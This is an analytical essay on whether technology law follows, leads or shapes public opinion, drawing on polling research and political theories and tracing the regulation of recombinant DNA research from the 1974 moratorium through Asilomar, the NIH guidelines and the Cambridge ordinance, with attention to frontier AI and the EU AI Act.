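# Public Opinion and Technology Law: Which Came First, and What It Means for Frontier AI

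## What it means for law to follow, lead or shape public opinion

Public opinion and law influence each other, and scholars have disputed for more than a century which usually changes first. The question is harder for new technologies because most people know little about them when they arrive, legislators may know hardly more, and the technology can change while everyone is still learning. A rule adopted at that stage may respond to public demand, or it may come before any demand and shape what people think of the technology.

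Most of the historical evidence comes from four technologies. Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA, often from different species, into a molecule that can copy itself inside a living cell. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is the fertilisation of a human egg outside the body, after which doctors transfer the embryo to a womb. The first such birth was in Oldham in 1978, according to the ministers' foreword to Britain's draft *Human Tissue and Embryos Bill*. Genetically modified crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, for instance to help them survive a weedkiller. Internet platforms are services, such as social networks and video sites, that carry what their users post.

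Frontier AI, the newest case, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), describes general-purpose systems as able to do many different tasks, such as writing, coding, translating and generating images.

### Three patterns and two alternatives

Commentators on technology often describe the same sequence, in which advocates praise a new tool, problems accumulate, the public calls for intervention, and policymakers respond with rules. *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (Brookings, 2025) gives cars, television and the internet as examples, but provides no dates or polls for any of them.

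Law follows opinion when a legislature or agency adopts a rule after public demand for it is measurable, and partly because of that demand. Timing alone is not enough, because many rules come after a poll showing support, and legislators adopt some of those for other reasons.

Law leads opinion when the authorities adopt a rule while most people have no settled view or disagree with it. This is easier to establish because it requires only a good poll and the date the rule was adopted, not proof of the legislators' motives.

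Law shapes opinion when people's views change because a rule exists, and this can happen whether the law followed opinion or led it. A parliament may strengthen a public demand by legislating in response to it. Legislating may also weaken the demand, as in the thermostatic response, where people want less of a policy once government has supplied more.

In *Law and Public Opinion in England during the Nineteenth Century*, a set of lectures first published in 1905, the English jurist A. V. Dicey (1917) wrote that he believed opinion had closely governed English legislation in that century. He thought this was unusual and gave three reasons why it need not happen. People may live by custom and hold no opinion about changing the law. The opinion that changes the law may belong to a few people, or to one, as when Peter the Great remade Russia without much regard for what Russians thought. Or the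 country may lack a legislature that responds to opinion, as France did before 1789. The modern counterparts are a public that has never heard of a laboratory technique, a committee of specialists that drafts the rules for it, and a parliament that takes ten years to act.

Dicey also held that laws "foster or create law-making opinion". He argued that the Divorce Act of 1857 not only made divorces easier to get but also spread the belief that marriage is a contract that the parties should be able to end when it fails. He thought this belief was closely related to the later acts on married women's property. In his view, a principle gains prestige once Parliament has recognised it, and even a law that fails can help its principle, because supporters can argue that it did not go far enough. He admitted that in this case he could hardly tell whether opinion had done more to produce the laws or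 the laws to produce the opinion.

Dicey's method made the difficulty worse. He had no polls, and he considered only opinion that had affected legislation, looking for its record in the statute book and the law reports. Because he drew his evidence of public opinion partly from statutes, he would naturally find that the statutes matched it.

In two other possible cases, neither opinion nor law influences the other. An outside event, such as an accident or a scandal, can change both at once. Or the two may be unconnected, as when a government carries out an old treaty obligation while the public is growing anxious for other reasons.

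### What counts as law

Statutes are the obvious case, and they often use licences. Britain's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* makes it an offence to carry out certain procedures without one. Under the government's *Human fertilisation and embryology licence* scheme, a clinic that offers IVF must hold a separate licence from a dedicated regulator for each of its premises.

Funding conditions can have a similar effect. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, attaches safety guidelines to its grants. The NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* applies the guidelines to every such project at an institution that takes NIH money for this kind of work, including projects that somebody else pays for. An institution that ignores them may lose its award. The City of Cambridge, Massachusetts, turned the grant conditions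 of the time into law. Its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines, with a few added requirements, binding on every laboratory in the city and set a fine of $200 a day for violations.

The softer end of the range consists of guidelines and promises with no direct legal penalty, which lawyers call soft law. By late 2025 at least 12 AI companies had published what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe the tests and precautions a company intends to adopt as its models grow more capable. A small number of jurisdictions are starting to make such practices legal requirements, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the IISD's summary of the report's 2026 edition. A moratorium, or declared pause on an activity, can be voluntary or binding, so it can fall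 anywhere on this range.

Some laws exist to prevent regulation. *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1996, bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. It declares a policy of keeping the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation" and bars liability under any inconsistent state law. This is an example of preemption, in which a higher level of government stops lower levels from making their own rules. A count of restrictions alone would miss this choice by Congress, which had large consequences. Inaction can also reflect public opinion. Dicey pointed out that public opinion sometimes prevents a law from being passed, which leaves no record in the statute book.

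### Which date to use

A law can have several dates, and whether the law or public opinion came first may depend on which date a writer picks. For example, the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, the European Parliament and the Council agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024). Its rules began to apply later. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025 for the duties on makers of general-purpose models and a year after that for most other rules.

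The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) expected the EU AI Act to be fully effective by 2027. An amending regulation of July 2026 then postponed the rules for many high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring and credit decisions, to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside already regulated products to August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

ChatGPT, which introduced many people to this kind of AI, came out in November 2022, between the proposal of the EU's AI Act and the final agreement on it. If the act is dated by its proposal, Europe appears to have moved before most of its citizens had a view of such systems, but if it is dated by the final agreement, the law appears to have followed a year of public excitement and alarm.

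Which date to use for a law depends on the question. When asking whether public opinion caused the decision, the dates of proposal and adoption matter, because nothing that happened afterwards can have caused them. When asking whether living under the law changed people's minds, the date it began to apply is usually better, although publicity about a bill can change minds well before then.

### What a poll measures

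An opinion is harder to date than a law, partly because a poll can measure several different things. Direction is the side a person takes, and intensity is how strongly they take it. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues, so someone may strongly favour a rule on gene editing but never think of it when voting. A poll can also measure the share of people who answer "don't know", which depends heavily on whether the pollster offers that answer.

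David Moore's *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls* (2011) shows how far these choices can move a result. In the summer of 2011, the Marist and Quinnipiac polls asked New Yorkers whether they favoured more bicycle lanes. Neither explicitly offered "no opinion" as a choice, and both found a large majority in favour, with only 6 or 7 percent lacking a view. Moore polled the city on the same subject but also asked people how upset they would be if the opposite of what they favoured happened. He counted those who would not be upset as having no real opinion. By that measure, most New Yorkers had no real opinion, and the rest were about equally divided.

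Moore's rule is probably too strict, since a mild preference is still a preference. But a politician who wants to know how many people will complain learns more from his figure than from the other two.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that "AI requires regulation". The answers show how much people agree or disagree, but not whether they care about AI more than about rent, or which regulation they have in mind.

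### Non-attitudes

A non-attitude is an answer given on the spot by someone who held no view before the interviewer asked. The classic account is the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 paper *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, which drew on interviews that put the same policy questions to the same American voters several times over four years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

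Converse then found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If people had been slowly revising their views, the more recent answers would have been the better predictor. He concluded that the public must contain two groups, one with fixed opinions and one whose answers varied at random. This "black and white" model fitted almost perfectly for one question, on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions less well, which Converse put down to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

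To see what the model implies, suppose six people in twenty hold a fixed view and the other fourteen guess. Seven of the guessers will give the same answer twice by chance, which together with the six makes the thirteen that Converse observed. Now suppose all six favour a new rule. Half of the guessers will say they favour it too, so a poll will show 65 percent support for a rule that 30 percent of people actually want.

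Converse found that respondents who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the standard questions about it. The questions worked for people who cared about the subject, which counters the objection that they were simply bad. He called such groups issue publics, and found that the one for housing and power included less than 20 percent of the electorate.

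Answers were also less stable on questions further from daily life. Answers about jobs and race changed less than answers about foreign aid. A technique that few people have seen or used is very far from daily life, which is the main reason to distrust early polls about it.

Pollsters can collect opinions on things that do not exist. *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati notice of an article in that magazine, describes how the university's political scientist George Bishop asked people whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. A third gave a firm opinion, although Bishop had invented the act.

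Yet such answers may not be the coin flips Converse described. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, repeated the exercise in Britain and found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on a non-existent issue, while those who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely. Sturgis and Smith infer that respondents guess what the question means, then answer based on party loyalty and whatever is in the news.

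If so, early polls on a technology do contain information, but much of it is about trust in government or in companies. This changes the arithmetic above, because guesses influenced by the general mood do not split evenly and can shift together when the mood changes.

A poll question about an unfamiliar subject usually has to begin with an explanation, which can itself influence the answers. Moore cites a 2010 poll on airport body scanners that gave respondents the arguments on each side before asking their opinion. It found 64 percent in support, 32 percent opposed and only 4 percent unsure. He calls the result hypothetical because at best it predicts what people would think if everyone heard those arguments in those words. Best and McDermott, in *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, ran experiments on opinion about the USA Patriot Act, a real but poorly understood law, and warn that pollsters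 "could end up manufacturing, rather than measuring, public opinion".

A single early poll showing a majority for regulation is weak evidence that the public demands it. The evidence is much stronger if the majority remains when people are offered a "don't know" option, asked the question in different words, and interviewed a second time.

### Why order does not settle cause

Even perfect polls would not settle whether public opinion led to a law. Suppose newspapers reveal in February that a delivery-drone company has hidden several crashes. In March a poll finds that 60 percent of people want the government to license drones, and in June parliament passes a licensing law.

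The same three dates fit several explanations. Law may have followed opinion, if the scandal angered the public and members of parliament read the poll and acted. Law may have led, if the transport ministry had drafted the bill the previous autumn and already had the votes, and most of the 60 percent were answering a question they had never considered. Law may have shaped opinion while still in draft, if the ministry published its bill in December and three months of debate taught people that drones are the kind of thing that needs a licence. The scandal may also have affected voters and legislators separately, so that the law would have passed without any poll. Or the law may merely have carried out an aviation treaty, in which case the public's anger had nothing to do with the vote in June.

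Different kinds of evidence can rule out different accounts of how law and public opinion are related. A dated record of one case, with drafts and minutes, can show that a bill existed before a scandal and what its sponsors said they were doing, but not what would have happened had the public felt otherwise. Repeated polls show when opinion moved, but not why. Statistical studies of many issues can show whether opinion usually moves before policy. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) found that in the United States from 1935 to 1979 the two often changed together, especially on salient issues, and that opinion affected policy more than the reverse. Such an average is a poor guide to any single law, especially one on a technology that few people have heard of. A difference-in-differences study compares the change in opinion where a law took effect with the change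 where it did not. It can isolate the law's effect on opinion if opinion in the two places would otherwise have changed alike, but it cannot show why the law passed. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different information or wording, so they can be confident about what changed the answers, but not that the change will last a month or that any legislator will notice it.

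## What theories predict about the order of opinion and law

Political scientists, lawyers and technology scholars have developed separate theories of how public opinion, law and new technology affect one another. Most of these theories imply that some events happen before others, so a dated record of events can be evidence for or against them. However, some predict the same order for different reasons.

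### Governments that respond to opinion

The simplest theory is that elected governments do roughly what voters want. Politicians who hope to keep their seats adjust policy to match public opinion, and voters can remove those who don't. On this view, public demand for a rule on a new technology should be measurable before the rule is adopted, and places where demand never rose should be slower to adopt one.

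Politicians can also respond to opinion that does not exist yet. A minister who expects voters to be furious after the first serious accident has a reason to legislate before it happens. The law would then precede any visible public demand, even though fear of voters produced it. This makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can always reply that the government anticipated the demand. That reply is credible only if letters or minutes show that ministers were thinking about voters at the time.

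The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, pointed out that politicians would have little reason to follow opinion if the public never noticed what they did. He compared an attentive public to a thermostat. When policy is "colder" than people like, they ask for more of it, and once government has supplied more, they ask less. In symbols,

R = P* − P

where P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the level it has, and R is how much more (or less) it wants.

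Suppose the rules on a technology have a strictness score from 0 to 100. The public prefers 70 and the law provides 40, so R, the demand for more regulation, is 30. A new law then raises P, the actual strictness, to 60, and R falls to 10. Demand has dropped by two-thirds, even though the public still prefers 70. If the law had raised P to 80 instead, R would be −10, and the public would want looser rules.

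Demand (R) can change because preferences (P*) change or because policy (P) does, which Wlezien wrote as ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP. If an accident after the new law raises P* from 70 to 90 while P stays at 60, R returns to 30. A pollster who asked only whether people wanted more regulation would get the same answer as before the law and might conclude that nothing had happened.

A poll's wording therefore determines what it measures. The surveys Wlezien used asked whether government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on something. He measured R by subtracting the share answering "too much" from the share answering "too little". He had no direct measure of P*, so he used stand-ins, such as Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union for defence spending. In technology polls, a question about how strict the rules should be comes closer to P*, while a question about whether they should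 be stricter measures R. A fall in R after a law passes is not evidence that people have turned against the law.

If politicians and the public respond to each other, demand should rise first, policy should follow, and demand should then fall. Politicians who follow opinion create a positive association between demand and policy, because policy grows when demand is high, while a public that reacts to policy creates a negative one. Wlezien therefore argued that if demand fell as spending grew, the pattern could not come from politicians following the public.

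The theory needs a fairly attentive public, yet many people in Converse's interviews seemed to answer at random. Wlezien assumed only that some people want more spending than others, and said that supposing they have a preferred budget in mind "would border on the absurd". He expected the public to respond where a policy is clear and news of it reaches people, and he allowed that in some fields there might be no response. He found a strong response on American defence spending and a weaker one on social programmes. Policy on a new technology may not meet these conditions for years. Few people could have reacted to a change in the safety requirements for laboratory grants, because few would have heard of it.

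### Policies that change later opinion

In the thermostat model, a law satisfies a demand, but theorists of policy feedback hold that a law can also create one. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". *Policy Feedback* (2022), by Béland, Campbell and Weaver, treats this line as an early statement of the idea and reviews several ways in which laws can create demand.

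Some policies create beneficiaries who then defend them. Pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War increased the membership of the main veterans' organisation, the Grand Army of the Republic, which set up a committee in Washington to lobby for pensions. Social Security, the federal old-age pension, gave older Americans more income and free time, both of which make people more likely to take part in politics. It also gave them something in common that parties and interest groups could appeal to. The officials who ran the programme became some of its most effective advocates in Congress.

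People also learn from a policy how the state regards them. In the United States, welfare claimants whose payments depended on a case worker's discretion came to see government in general as arbitrary, while recipients of Social Security felt more able than other citizens to influence it. Once people and firms have made plans around a policy, changing it disrupts those plans, so the policy becomes harder to remove even if few would choose it if they were starting over. The political scientist Paul Pierson called this a lock-in effect.

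Laws on technology could work in the same ways. A clinic that has paid to meet licensing conditions has a reason to defend licensing against competitors who would do without it. A company that has built its business on protection from lawsuits will fight to keep it, and customers may support the company if they fear losing the service.

Feedback from a policy can also weaken its support. European policy on biofuels began with the backing of farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups. Part of that coalition turned against it as the effects on land use and food prices became better understood, and the European Union reduced its support for biofuels but did not end it. In the United States, fossil fuel companies and electric utilities fought state clean-energy laws harder once they realised how much the laws could cost them. Backlash seems most likely when a policy threatens something an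 organised group already has, because people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

A policy may also have no feedback if people do not see that government is behind it. A provision of the 2010 health care law let Americans under 26 stay on their parents' insurance. It was popular and widely used, but it did not lead more young people to vote. One explanation is that the insurance was private and their parents paid for it.

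This is a particular problem for safety rules. The benefit of a good safety rule is often an accident that does not happen, and nobody feels grateful for that, while the firms that pay for the rule know exactly what it costs. A visible licence on a clinic wall might win some loyalty, but a requirement to test a product before release probably will not. Safety rules are therefore likely to create weaker constituencies than pensions do, and perhaps stronger opponents.

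If the theory is right that laws shape opinion, attitudes should change once a law is in place. The change should be largest among the people the law affects and grow as they live with it. Comparing countries is not enough to show this. People in countries with private social services support private provision more, but Béland and colleagues note that those countries may have chosen private services because their people already favoured them.

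### Laws that express a norm

A law may also change opinion by declaring something right or wrong, apart from any fine or benefit it brings. American legal scholars including Cass Sunstein and Richard McAdams developed this idea, known as the expressive theory of law. It is the modern form of Dicey's belief that the Divorce Act of 1857 spread a new idea of marriage.

One explanation is authority. People who respect a legislature or court treat its decision as a reason to think that the conduct is wrong or acceptable. Another is information. People often do not know what their neighbours think, so they may take a law as a sign of it and change their own behaviour to avoid disapproval. With a new technology, this inference could easily be wrong. If a small committee of specialists writes a rule and the public assumes that it reflects a consensus, the rule could help to create majority support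 that did not exist before.

Béland and colleagues cite studies in which support for smoking bans and same-sex marriage rose after legal changes. Other mechanisms, such as familiarity, could also produce these results. The expressive theory predicts more specifically that, because a declaration needs no enforcement, opinion should move when people hear of the law, even before it takes effect and even among people it does not affect. An effect that depends on money or licences should appear only later and mostly among the people who receive them. The expressive effect should also be weak, or reversed, among people who distrust the institution that made the law.

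The expressive theory and the thermostat theory can both hold for the same law. In the earlier example, the public prefers regulation at 70 (P*) and has it at 40 (P). Suppose a law raises P to 60 and, by labelling the technology dangerous, also persuades people to want stricter rules, raising P* to 80. R then falls from 30 to 20. A poll asking whether there should be more regulation would show demand falling, even though people now want stricter rules. To separate the two effects, researchers have to ask how strict people think the rules should be, as well as whether they want more regulation.

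### Whether law can keep up with technology

The theories so far would apply to pensions as readily as to genetic engineering, but the British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty specific to new technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to prevent harm from a technology, people must know what the harm will be while they can still change the technology, and that this is rarely possible. In the early stages control is easy, but people don't know enough about the effects to justify it. By the time the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

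In restating the argument, *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that an early technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only once people use it widely and build it into their economic and social life. The widespread use that reveals the harm also makes the technology hard to change.

Collingridge's argument, though not about polls, implies that early law will usually lead public opinion, because the public cannot have a settled view of effects that nobody knows. Later law may follow opinion, but by then the public includes users and owners with a stake in the technology. The best time to act, if there is one, may come when public demand for action is weak.

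His claim is hard to test because it is a matter of degree. Governments phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer after decades of use in refrigerators and spray cans. The phase-out took time and money, as he would have expected, but it worked. A clear counterexample would be a law that changed a widespread technology quickly and cheaply, or an early law that anticipated the real harms.

Genus and Stirling complain that writers often cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of Collingridge's work, much of which is about escaping it. He recommended keeping several technical options open, so that society does not depend on one, and preferring decisions that people can correct later. For example, a system of many small units is easier to change than one that relies on a few very large plants. In law, this would favour rules that a regulator can revise without a new statute.

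The dilemma resembles the "pacing problem", the worry that technology changes faster than law can. *What is the Collingridge dilemma*, from the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, notes that writers have also called Collingridge's point about timing the pacing problem, but the two claims differ. Parliaments that could legislate overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because they would not know what to forbid. The pacing problem is that legislating is slow even with perfect knowledge, because a statute needs drafting, votes and a start date, while a company can release a product without them.

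If the pacing problem is real, rules should arrive long after the technology and fit an earlier version of it. This doesn't directly predict when public opinion will form. Opinion may move even more slowly than law, so a law can lag behind a technology and still come before public opinion.

The idea that law lags behind technology has critics. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science, technology and law, calls it the "law-lag narrative". She argues that law helps make technologies from the start, through means such as research funding, patents, contracts and liability rules. Her term for how societies create technologies and the rules of social life together is "co-production". On this view, it makes no sense to ask when law caught up, because the technology would not have taken the form it did without law.

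In *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm apply the argument to artificial intelligence. They point out that governments had been publishing strategies to speed up the technology since at least 2017, and that some offered tax breaks to AI companies. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes. Doezema and Frahm also see the EU's AI Act as a way to encourage use, since its declared aim was to give people the confidence to embrace AI. A single European rule can displace stricter national measures, such as the Italian data regulator's decision to block ChatGPT.

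The first draft of the AI Act left out general-purpose AI, and then ChatGPT came out. Those who believe in a legal lag think technology had overtaken the lawmakers. Doezema and Frahm blame the omission partly on lobbying by large technology companies, which wanted the duties to fall on the businesses using their systems. If they are right, the apparent slowness was partly a choice, and drafts and lobbying records would be better evidence of that than the dates of events.

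Their evidence shows that governments played an active part, but it gives weaker support to their subtitle, "The law isn't lagging, it's leading". Most of what they list is money, strategy papers and ethical guidelines that they themselves describe as unenforceable. The fairest reading of their examples seems to be that states led in promoting technology but lagged in protecting people from it. Co-production is also so broad a theory that hardly any record could contradict it, because every modern technology has depended on some law of property or contract. It becomes testable if narrowed to the claim that laws promoting a technology come before the public debate about it and shape what people then debate.

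### Attention and opportunity

Both remaining theories are about when governments act, and in both the amount of attention an issue gets matters more than which side people take. The economist Anthony Downs set out the issue-attention cycle in a 1972 article on the American environmental movement. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists his five stages. In the first, a problem exists but gets little public attention. In the second, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", people suddenly notice it and are eager for a solution. In the third, they realise what real progress would cost. In the fourth, interest gradually declines, and in the fifth, the "post-problem" stage, other concerns have replaced the issue.

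Peters and Hogwood pointed out that Downs did not make clear whether government acts before interest fades. If it does, the burst of concern leaves behind agencies and programmes that "will not automatically self-destruct" when people lose interest; otherwise, it may leave little behind. They counted changes in the US federal bureaucracy and found that activity usually peaked during the period of greatest public concern or just after it.

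Downs's cycle suggests that a law on a new technology should pass fairly soon after an alarm, or not until the next one, and that public interest should fall in either case. The thermostat model also predicts that demand falls after a law passes, so polls taken before and after a law in one country can't show which theory is right. Comparing that country with one that had the same alarm but passed no law would help. If demand fell there too, Downs's cycle is the better explanation. If it stayed high there, the law probably did satisfy people in the country that passed it.

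In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon offered a different account of timing. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises his framework, in which policymaking consists of three largely independent streams: the problems competing for attention, the solutions specialists are developing, and the state of politics. Occasionally a policy window opens, a short period in which advocates can join the three. Kingdon called the people who put time and money into doing this policy entrepreneurs.

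Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* says a policy window can open because of a new problem or a new definition of one, a change of government, or a change in the national mood. Hudson's *National Mood* quotes Kingdon's description of that mood as a large part of the public "thinking along common lines", and adds that it is different from poll results. A politician may sense it from letters and meetings, and may be wrong.

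Policy windows are brief, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that most close before anyone has used them. Because attention moves on so quickly, solutions may have to exist before policymakers take an interest in the problem. This makes the order more complicated than in the other theories. Public alarm may decide when a law passes but have little influence on its contents, which specialists settled years earlier. The drone ministry described above, which drafted its bill before the scandal, would be a typical case. Whether its law followed or led opinion depends on whether one means the date it passed or what it contained.

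Kingdon's theory has a weakness, because a window is easy to find once a law has passed. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge criticism that researchers applying the framework have often defined and measured its main concepts inconsistently. Testing the theory fairly would require identifying windows without looking at the outcome, including those that closed without any action.

### Predictions and counter-evidence

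| Theory | Predicted order | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive government | Demand rises, then law follows | Laws pass at the same rate where demand never rose, and ministers' papers show no concern for voters |
| Thermostat | Demand rises, law follows, demand for more falls | People know of the new law but want more at the same rate as before, with no change in preferred strictness |
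| Policy feedback | Law comes first, then groups and attitudes change among those it affects | Attitudes change just as much where there is no such law |
| Expressive law | Law comes first, then opinion moves on the news of it, even among people it does not touch | Opinion moves only among people who gain or lose by the law |
| Collingridge's dilemma | Early law comes before settled opinion; late law follows evidence of harm and meets resistance | Late laws change widespread technologies quickly and cheaply |
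| Pacing problem | Technology comes first and law arrives late | Enforceable rules fit the current technology when they take effect |
| Co-production (narrow form) | Promoting laws come before public debate and shape it | Debate forms first and the promoting laws come later |
| Issue-attention cycle | Alarm, then law soon or not at all, then fading interest | Interest stays high for years, or laws pass in quiet periods |
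| Policy window | Solution first, then an opening, then law | Officials devise the rule from scratch after the alarm, or pass it with no opening |

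## The record on recombinant DNA research, 1974–1987

The history of recombinant DNA research fits poorly with theories in which public demand comes first. The scientists doing the research were the first to ask for limits on it, and national rules were in force before most Americans could have formed an opinion on the subject.

### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, heard about the plan and telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that part of his work, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Fredrickson, who was director of the NIH when it issued its first rules on the research.

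The worry spread two years later, at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, where Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described an enzyme that cuts DNA so that pieces from different organisms will stick together. The scientists present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. They also voted, by a narrow majority, to publish their letter in the journal *Science*, according to *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised Congress.

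The Academy asked Berg to lead a study group, which reported on 18 July 1974. The group asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. The group also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

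Only the opinion of colleagues enforced this moratorium, yet there is no known violation of it, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a federal commission considering human cloning. The NIH created its committee in October 1974 with twelve members, all from molecular biology and related fields. Its charter described it as "a technical committee, established to look at a specific problem".

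The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Berg drew up the final guest list of about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. On the third day the participants received an open letter in which Science for the People, an activist group that included bacterial geneticists, objected to decisions made "without public participation" and asked for the moratorium to continue. The participants never formally discussed the letter at the conference.

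That evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that government would insist on a say in the matter, and described how courts might hold them liable for accidents. One suggested that the secretary of labor might have final authority over their experiments. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish what they had begun. The organisers stayed up to draft a statement that would let most work resume under safeguards matched to its supposed risk. They put it to a vote by show of hands just before lunch the next day. Only four or five people voted against it, among them James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause seven months earlier. Stanley Cohen, who also voted against it, protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its final wording.

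So fear of government was one reason for the agreement. This resembles the anticipatory version of responsive government described above, except that scientists did the anticipating, and they mainly feared officials and courts.

On 28 February the NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Cook-Deegan dates the adoption to the conference's closing day. The first newspaper reports from Asilomar could have been at most a day old.

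### Rules attached to grants

The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They classified experiments by their potential danger and required two kinds of containment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory benches to sealed rooms with controlled air. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria and weakened DNA carriers that were unlikely to survive if they escaped. Scientists could use a new carrier for the more sensitive experiments only after the NIH had certified it. Each institution needed a local committee to oversee safety.

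The NIH never had authority over most commercial biotechnology firms, according to *Regulation of Biotechnology Products*, an article in the *Ohio Journal of Science*. So the threat of losing grants put strong pressure on university departments but none on drug companies that paid for their own research.

The NIH knew about the gap in coverage of private research before it published its guidelines. On 2 June 1976 Fredrickson met about 30 industry representatives, who seemed reluctant to promise to comply, mainly because they feared exposing trade secrets. Other federal agencies that funded such research agreed to adopt the guidelines. In March 1977 a committee of those agencies concluded that existing law could not reach all private work and recommended a new statute. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that most industries complied voluntarily.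 That may well be true, but nobody had the power to verify it by inspecting them.

The NIH could change its guidelines without a vote in Congress, and it did so often. It proposed looser rules in September 1977, and a revised version took effect on 22 December 1978. The revision lowered the containment level for almost every kind of experiment, exempted some experiments altogether and let the local committees approve projects. In January 1980 the NIH relaxed the rules for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 percent of studies. It loosened the rules further that November, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12.

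Two prominent scientists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed turning what remained of the NIH guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The NIH's advisory committee rejected the idea in February 1982, voting 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The NIH published that version in April, its fifth set of guidelines in forty months.

Collingridge would have recognised the advantage of rules that officials can easily correct. Critics saw that every correction loosened the rules. *Red Tape and DNA*, an article by Chira in Harvard's student newspaper, quotes Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complaining in 1978 that "there's only one way these restrictions are going, and that's down". The restrictions did keep loosening over the next four years. Whether King was right to object depends on the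 safety evidence, which also mattered in Congress.

### Cambridge forces a public decision

Harvard University wanted to build a moderate-containment laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, led a campaign to ban the work in the city. After public meetings in the summer of 1976, the city council imposed a three-month moratorium and later extended it by four months. Elected politicians ordered this pause, unlike the one in 1974, and many of the researchers resented it bitterly.

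The council also appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, nine citizens with no background in recombinant DNA. They spent six months studying the subject and hearing from scientists who disagreed with one another. The board recommended letting the research go ahead, on terms that OTA considered not substantially different from the NIH guidelines. The council agreed in February 1977 and ended the moratorium. The resulting ordinance required private companies in Cambridge to follow rules that they could ignore elsewhere.

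OTA thought the process mattered more than the result, because it showed that ordinary citizens could learn enough about a highly technical subject to set sensible conditions. The board's agreement with the NIH also counts in favour of the scientists' rules, because its nine members had no stake in the research and reached a position close to the specialists' original one after half a year of argument.

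Cambridge is the clearest example in this case of law following public demand, though the demand came from people who attended meetings and the councillors who listened to them. Converse would have called them an issue public. The views of the rest of the city are unknown. Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Princeton, New Jersey, had similar disputes, and several states and towns passed their own rules.

### Why Congress passed nothing

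In March 1977 protesters at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences sang "We shall not be cloned". Two bills to regulate the research were already before Congress, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. Cook-Deegan recalls that people took legislation for granted and argued only about its contents. The proposals ranged from licences for laboratories to a total moratorium until somebody had assessed the risks. Four committees held long hearings. One Senate bill, S. 1217, and one House bill, H.R. 11192, passed full committee, but neither reached a vote on the floor. A narrower bill in 1980, which would only have required private researchers to notify the government of their work, also failed.

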